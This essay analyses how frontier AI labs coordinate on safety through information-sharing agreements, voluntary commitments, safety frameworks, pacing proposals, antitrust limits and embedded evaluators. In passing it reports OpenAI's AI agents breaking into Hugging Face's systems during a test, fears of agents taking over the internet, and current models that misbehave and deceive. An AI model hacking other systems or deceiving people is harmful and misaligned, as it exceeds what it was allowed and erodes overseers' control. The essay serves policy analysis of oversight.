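In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

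- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it
- capabilities of concern, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating without human control.

The Partnership on AI never had anything like this, and was probably too large for it. A group of six members, all with similar secrets to protect, can more easily accept the risk of revealing a weakness.

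Sharing is still voluntary, and labs have more reason to share some categories of information than others. If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, both can fix it and neither falls behind. A lab that reports a dangerous new capability also reveals its progress, and in Ding's model labs with a valuable lead often prefer to stay silent for that reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement successfully, citing security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols as examples. Every lab gains from sharing most of these.

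In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage companies to share information. It suggested bringing in cybersecurity specialists, who have more experience exchanging this kind of information. It also described how a developer might informally brief a government agency about a novel capability or early test results.

Members may have started using the Forum for a more commercial purpose in 2026. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, a second-hand summary that deserves some caution, describes them cooperating against "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains a smaller model on the answers of a rival's larger one. The copy can reportedly reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with far less computing power. Members plainly gain from stopping this, so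 their cooperation here is little evidence of whether they would cooperate against their own interests. This cooperation could also make it harder to bring Chinese labs into a safety agreement later.

### Promises to governments

Five days before the founders announced the Forum, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Inflection made voluntary commitments to the White House. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the companies had agreed to security testing done partly by independent experts, but that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

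Most of the promises in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), catalogued by AGORA, concerned each company's own products, but one concerned cooperation with other labs. The signatories agreed to work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for developing common standards. Within a week, four of them met the last part of this commitment by founding the Frontier Model Forum.

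Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed the voluntary commitments in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

Meanwhile, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many of the names were the same, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also listed G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and China's Zhipu from Asia. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 companies.

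The Seoul signatories promised more than the signatories of the White House commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, so it could set lenient ones. But the promise made no exception for a company whose rivals were acting irresponsibly. The signatories agreed only to work towards sharing information with other labs.

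### How well the companies kept their word

There was early reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

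*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most careful measurement of how well companies have kept those commitments. It scored all 16 signatories on a detailed rubric, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

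The evidence doesn't show that the Forum is responsible for this. The same six companies were also among the original seven signatories, so the commitments fitted their business from the start, whereas some later signatories mainly sell software or chips. The six can also afford staff to write safety reports. Because the researchers relied on public information, a low score may also mean that a company did the work without publicizing it.

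That last uncertainty was partly the government's fault. The researchers found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. The commitments were often worded too vaguely to make clear what a company had to do to comply. After two years, a lab could not easily find out whether its competitors were keeping their promises, which it would need to know before relying on those promises.

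### Did more signatories mean weaker promises?

| Arrangement | Date | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 4 |
| White House commitments | September 2023 | 15 |
| Frontier Model Forum | May 2024 | 6 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 |
| White House commitments | July 2024 | 16 |
| Seoul commitments | February 2025 | 20 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 |

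The number of parties rose quickly for a year and a half. If each new party has to accept the text, the text will probably get weaker, as it probably did when the Future of Life Institute required 90% support for every Asilomar principle. Consistent with this, the Forum reached an agreement on sharing secrets, while the larger Partnership on AI did not. The scores also fit, at least at the extremes, because the last company to join the White House commitments scored lowest.

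The wording of the commitments suggests that larger groups did not make weaker promises. The Seoul text had more than twice as many signatories as the original White House one, from more countries, and, unlike the White House text, it included a promise not to build a model at all. The weakest text on cooperation came from one of the smallest groups. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face during a test, President Trump met the heads of several AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed what Trump called an accord on "super intelligence". This is his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

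Under the accord's four points, companies will monitor what their models can do and make sure the models do not hack into other systems, have an internal team check that these controls work, submit to independent assessment, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one", but each company could have adopted much the same four points on its own.

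Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing the accord, and that "morally binding" was Trump's description. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign it.

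A longer list of signatories did not reliably produce a weaker text. It may have weakened compliance, because a company risks little by signing a strong promise when nobody checks whether it keeps it, and governments had an interest in announcing as many names as possible. Politics probably affected the wording more than the number of companies did. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI, and a demanding accord would have looked like regulation.

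### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Anthropic published the first of the labs' own safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before it could continue. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", in which each lab's commitments put pressure on the others to match them.

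In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions for doing so: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

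Once anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, strict limits on OpenAI's model protect fewer people, while OpenAI still loses customers over them. The public admission is a safeguard because the company might leave its rules alone to avoid embarrassment.

The third condition is weaker than it looks if several labs adopt it. Suppose a reckless release creates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and each further lab that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each lab can fairly call its own contribution small, but four of them would raise the chance to 7%. A lab that only has to be safer than the worst offender can also lower its standard whenever the worst offender does. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among OpenAI's critics.

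The same revision made the framework more flexible in other ways, dropping the "low" and "medium" risk levels and leaving only "high" and "critical". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long critique on LessWrong, objected that OpenAI also no longer treated unforeseen dangers as a category to prepare for, and would instead revise the framework once those dangers became known. In a separate document published in 2026 to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

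### Anthropic gives up its unconditional promise

Anthropic's original commitment, as restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This applied regardless of what other labs did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping at least its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but does not promise to follow alone. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, points out that some of these recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.

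Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests could no longer rule out danger, but passing them did not prove that a model was dangerous. Slower laboratory trials finished after better models had appeared. Without clear results, it was hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

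Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, argues more generally that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. There is some reason to doubt the conclusion, since in Gan's model one lab slowing down by itself still made a catastrophe less likely. But Gan was modelling speed, and Anthropic was also worried about losing its influence over other developers.

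An appendix on competitors says when Anthropic will still hold back. Its strictest terms concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or have doubled the pace of AI progress. Set beside OpenAI's promises, they look like this:

| Promise | Situation | What the lab will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI first | Stop competing and help it |
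| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Perhaps relax its own requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every rival at the same level has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

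The table has no row for a close race in which at least one leading lab is careless, because Anthropic makes no firm commitment for that case. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, labs cut safety the most when the race is close. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, and noted this in the changelog in April. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

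Anthropic's terms are still closer to the 2019 paper by Askell and her co-authors than to OpenAI's 2018 clause. Anthropic offers to be careful if others are too, which is how a lab should behave in a stag hunt. OpenAI committed itself to far more in 2018, but its promise depended on a rival being trustworthy. Its 2025 provision lets it move part of the way towards the standards of an untrustworthy rival. Under both texts as they stood in 2025, OpenAI could in principle have been helping one competitor while loosening its rules because of another.

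Anthropic accepted more scrutiny in return for the weaker promise. It now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, shows the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and must have outside experts review them in certain circumstances. This could make the conditional terms more useful, because rivals will match Anthropic's caution only if they can see it.

### A standards body without a regulator

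Anthropic wrote in its new policy that, ideally, third parties would judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer, and that independent bodies might do this voluntarily until governments arranged it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

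The companies had first wanted the government involved. According to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. Days after that report, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord.

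The planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. It could therefore supply much of what the White House left out in 2023. Accrediting auditors would also strengthen the accord's promise of independent assessment by establishing who is qualified to do it. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

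*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the labs modeled the planned authority on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, and a federal agency supervises it, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs the nuclear industry's own inspectors. Without government backing, an AI authority could not compel a lab to join or punish one that left.

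Its founders also have to decide which models count as frontier. Li reports that the founders did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its rules.

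## Agreements between labs to slow down together

The White House accord and the planned standards authority concern how carefully each company works, and neither would limit how fast AI improves. By the autumn of 2026, many people inside the labs were asking for such a limit. They call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without halting development. Pacing would require each lab to give up only some of its speed, whereas OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would have required one lab to give up nearly everything. But all the leading labs would have to agree to slow down at about the same time.

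### Designs from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, that it should cover all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not act quickly. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI lab xAI the same year.

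The length of that pause had no connection with what any model could do. Later that year Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which test results would start and end each pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
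4. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

A lab may find that its new model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If it discloses this and stops alone, it falls behind its rivals. Under the scheme, its rivals stop comparable work too, so the lab loses much less by disclosing the finding. That would ease the problem of silence in Ding's model. But a lab that doesn't want to pause still has a reason not to test thoroughly.

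Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a lab pause.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it | It can dispute the danger or ignore the pressure |
| Agreement between labs | It has promised the others | Antitrust law restricts such promises |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every lab's models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | Every important lab has to accept the same auditor |
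| Legal duty | The law requires tests and a pause | Passing a law takes time, and it stops at the border |

The scheme also depends on tests that give clear results. When Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, one of its reasons was that its test results were no longer clear. Any trigger based on a failed test would now lead to arguments about whether the model had failed.

### The July statement

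In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The statement said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

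The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not yet ask any lab to use them. They were unusually senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the Google vice-president in charge of AI safety. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist, wrote in a personal comment that Demis Hassabis and other prominent leaders had already publicly supported the ability to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

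On 4 September, a separate statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) proposed roughly what Schulman had suggested. It called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The framework was not meant to replace government action, but the statement predicted that AI would advance faster than governments could respond.

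### Amodei's three steps

Eight days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the improvement of its models. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

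He proposed three steps, which the industry did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
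3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The first step supports the second, because a lab that cannot see inside its rivals has little reason to believe they are holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay in seeing a rival's progress undermines restraint, and evaluators inside the labs could also shorten that delay.

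Amodei did not specify a unit for the limit in the second step. Labs could limit the computing power they use for training, the gap between one model and the next, or the amount of research they hand over to AI. A cap on computing power would restrict the lab with the most chips most, while a cap on automated research would most restrict the lab whose models are best at it. Much of the negotiation would therefore be about which unit to use.

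He also explained why he had not supported the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research, but he also said that society needs time for public deliberation, which would have been just as true in 2023.

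### Endorsement without agreement

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed the essay the same day. Hassabis also backed it. This looked like a turning point because the leaders of four rival labs had publicly accepted that competition was making AI advance faster than it should.

A working agreement to slow down would have to specify which companies it binds, what they will limit and by how much, how long the limit lasts, who checks compliance, and what happens if a company breaks it. The four leaders settled none of these terms on 12 September. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait for legislation to start building confidence. However,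 a lab can meet safety requirements without slowing down.

The endorsements also required no sacrifice from the labs. A lab that intended to race would still want its rivals to slow down, so it would have good reason to praise the idea in public, just as a sincere lab would. The statements may have raised trust a little, but they are not evidence of which labs were sincere.

On 29 September, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make its AI "more persistent, capable and independent" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). All four labs signed the White House accord the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. These meetings could become a place to negotiate a limit, though Basu summed up the accord's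 terms partly as "press ahead". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

As of early December 2026, no joint limit on the pace of AI development appears to exist. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but it did so on its own, and the pause did not bind other labs.

### How antitrust law treats a joint slowdown

Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including unwritten ones. Courts consider some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, too harmful to justify. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

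An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a restriction on output. If they instead agreed to run the same safety tests before a release, that would look more like an ordinary industry standard, and a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. The tests might delay some models, but that would not be their purpose.

Safety alone is not much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court in effect held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade body could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar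 argument. They would do better to argue that a common standard helps competition, for example by letting customers trust products whose safety they cannot judge.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, examined ways AI companies might cooperate on safety, including OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. Working mainly with European law, they found real tension with competition law but thought careful design could reduce it. European law is somewhat more accommodating than American law, because companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers receive a fair share of them, and that the restriction is necessary and leaves some competition in place. American law has no equally explicit exception, and most of the leading labs are American.

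Amodei proposed that the government mediate between the labs or at least permit their discussions. He wrote that it would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

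According to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, the plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public. Amodei proposed a slowdown, and the other three accepted within hours. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination had begun earlier. They say that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would be under full competition.

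The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to labs agreeing privately to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could kill everyone if the most powerful companies controlled safety through self-serving agreements.

Proving the agreement may be difficult. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in such cases must describe facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The subscribers have public statements made on the same day, which is more than many plaintiffs have. But the companies can answer that four executives praised an idea that governments would mostly carry out, and promised each other nothing. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something,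 which is hard if no joint limit took effect.

The suit could still discourage the labs. Antitrust plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber would lose $12 a year, and the company would owe them $36, or $360 million a year for ten million subscribers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could afford to pay. A court order forbidding the agreement would probably hinder pacing more than the damages would.

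The four companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

### No exemption from Washington

Besides making their request in an essay, the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted that companies asking for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time were sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has often criticised technology companies, told a hearing that "there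 is no world" in which he would let companies that powerful collude.

Some opponents of the exemption did not oppose safety rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but also proposed a way for companies to hold safety talks until the federal government showed real leadership.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as normal safety cooperation or give it special protection. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that existing law was adequate but that guidance from the agencies would help. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department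 currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

One expert on the panel noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. At least one past antitrust case involved an alleged agreement about pace. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Another panelist, citing National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack both the authority and the expertise.

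Some lawyers believe the labs are exaggerating the antitrust obstacle. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about tests, incident reports and standards, and the labs had been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025. A limit on development speed is harder to fit into those routes, and the labs also have the strongest commercial excuse to delay it.

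A statute requiring every lab to slow down would remove most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a company was using regulation to benefit itself at its competitors' expense. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted similar accusations, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

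Critics who want more regulation have made a related point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he did not want the industry to police itself. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

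Whether pacing helps the leader depends on its design. If every lab has to improve at the same reduced rate, their order stays the same, which helps the leader. If the limit applies only to models above a certain capability, the leader reaches it first and the others can catch up. Expensive testing requirements favor large companies over startups unless small developers are exempt. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for some versions of the plan and weak for others, and a critic would have to say which version a bill contains.

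Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He admitted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that leading the field also accelerates it. Investors seem not to have expected the proposals to hurt the company. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and it is consistent with either view of Anthropic's motives, since a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it.

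### The lead over Chinese labs

Every 2026 pacing plan had to account for China. The lawsuit and the exemption concern American companies, and Chinese labs would not have to follow any limit those companies accepted. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) treats this as a decisive objection. Amodei also took it seriously, so his second step covers only democracies, and he promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

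If American labs slow down together while Chinese labs do not, the total delay before Chinese labs catch up cannot exceed the Americans' initial lead. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and cut their speed in half, while Chinese labs continue at the old American speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 16 months. In that time the American labs make eight months' worth of progress, eight months less than they would have made at full speed. If they cut their speed by a quarter instead, the lead lasts 32 months, but the total delay is still eight months.

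Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. American labs could do that alone only if their lead over China were at least that long, or if they let China pass them. He wanted to combine pacing with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and might lengthen the lead. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes such chips, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, according to Parekh.

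The arithmetic also assumes that Chinese labs do not depend on American progress. If they learn much from American models, by studying published work or training on the models' answers, they would slow down when the Americans did, and the same lead would allow a longer delay. It also matters what happens when the lead disappears. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also saw a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, there is little reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

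The best argument for Amodei's third step is that an uncontrollable system would threaten China as much as anyone. The US and Chinese governments have already taken a small step. Amodei wrote in November that the White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not limit anything, but it would give the two governments practice in telling each other about failures.

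### Evaluators inside the labs

Progress was fastest on the first step, since each company could take it alone. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

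OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

This is much more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other for their 2025 tests. An embedded evaluator may see a model before its release, or learn that a team has skipped a test. METR is now embedded in two of the leading labs. That resembles the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version, but the labs have not agreed to stop if METR finds something alarming at one of them. METR also could not freely tell one lab what it had learned at the other, because of confidentiality and because passing plans between competitors can help them collude.

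Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank. METR can embarrass a lab but cannot fine it. Embarrassment may be enough while a lab is recruiting safety-minded staff and asking governments to trust it, but it would only weakly restrain a lab that believed it was weeks from a decisive lead. Even without the power to punish, evaluators could tell labs whether the others were keeping a pacing agreement, if they could publish quickly and in enough detail. A delay that OpenAI requests for ordinary commercial reasons could make that information too old to use.

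### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei turned from coordination between labs to law, outlining federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing of the frontier. It would also let the government block risky training. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe.

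Under the speed limit, a lab that has built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

How much a wait slows a lab depends on how useful the new model is. During the wait, the lab can go on using its old one. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old, a wait of w days delays the next model by

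w × (1 − 1/k) days.

| How much faster research is with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

So the rule slows research little when AI adds little to it, and most when progress is in danger of accelerating out of control. If each generation of models also arrives sooner than the last, a fixed wait takes up a growing share of the time between generations. This should appeal to people who disagree about how close that danger is, because a lab that considers it remote should expect to lose almost nothing.

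The rule would also need definitions that a lab could exploit. A company might release many small improvements, none of which counts as a much stronger model, or describe the new model's work as something other than research. Evaluators inside the company could catch some of this, but an office across the country probably could not.

Anthropic thinks a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is about right for all labs, but it has accepted only 14 days while it is acting alone. The difference reflects the collective action problem and is consistent with Gan's finding that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

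Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the plan. The midterm elections may have improved its chances, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and several Democratic leaders and candidates have called for sweeping action on AI. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
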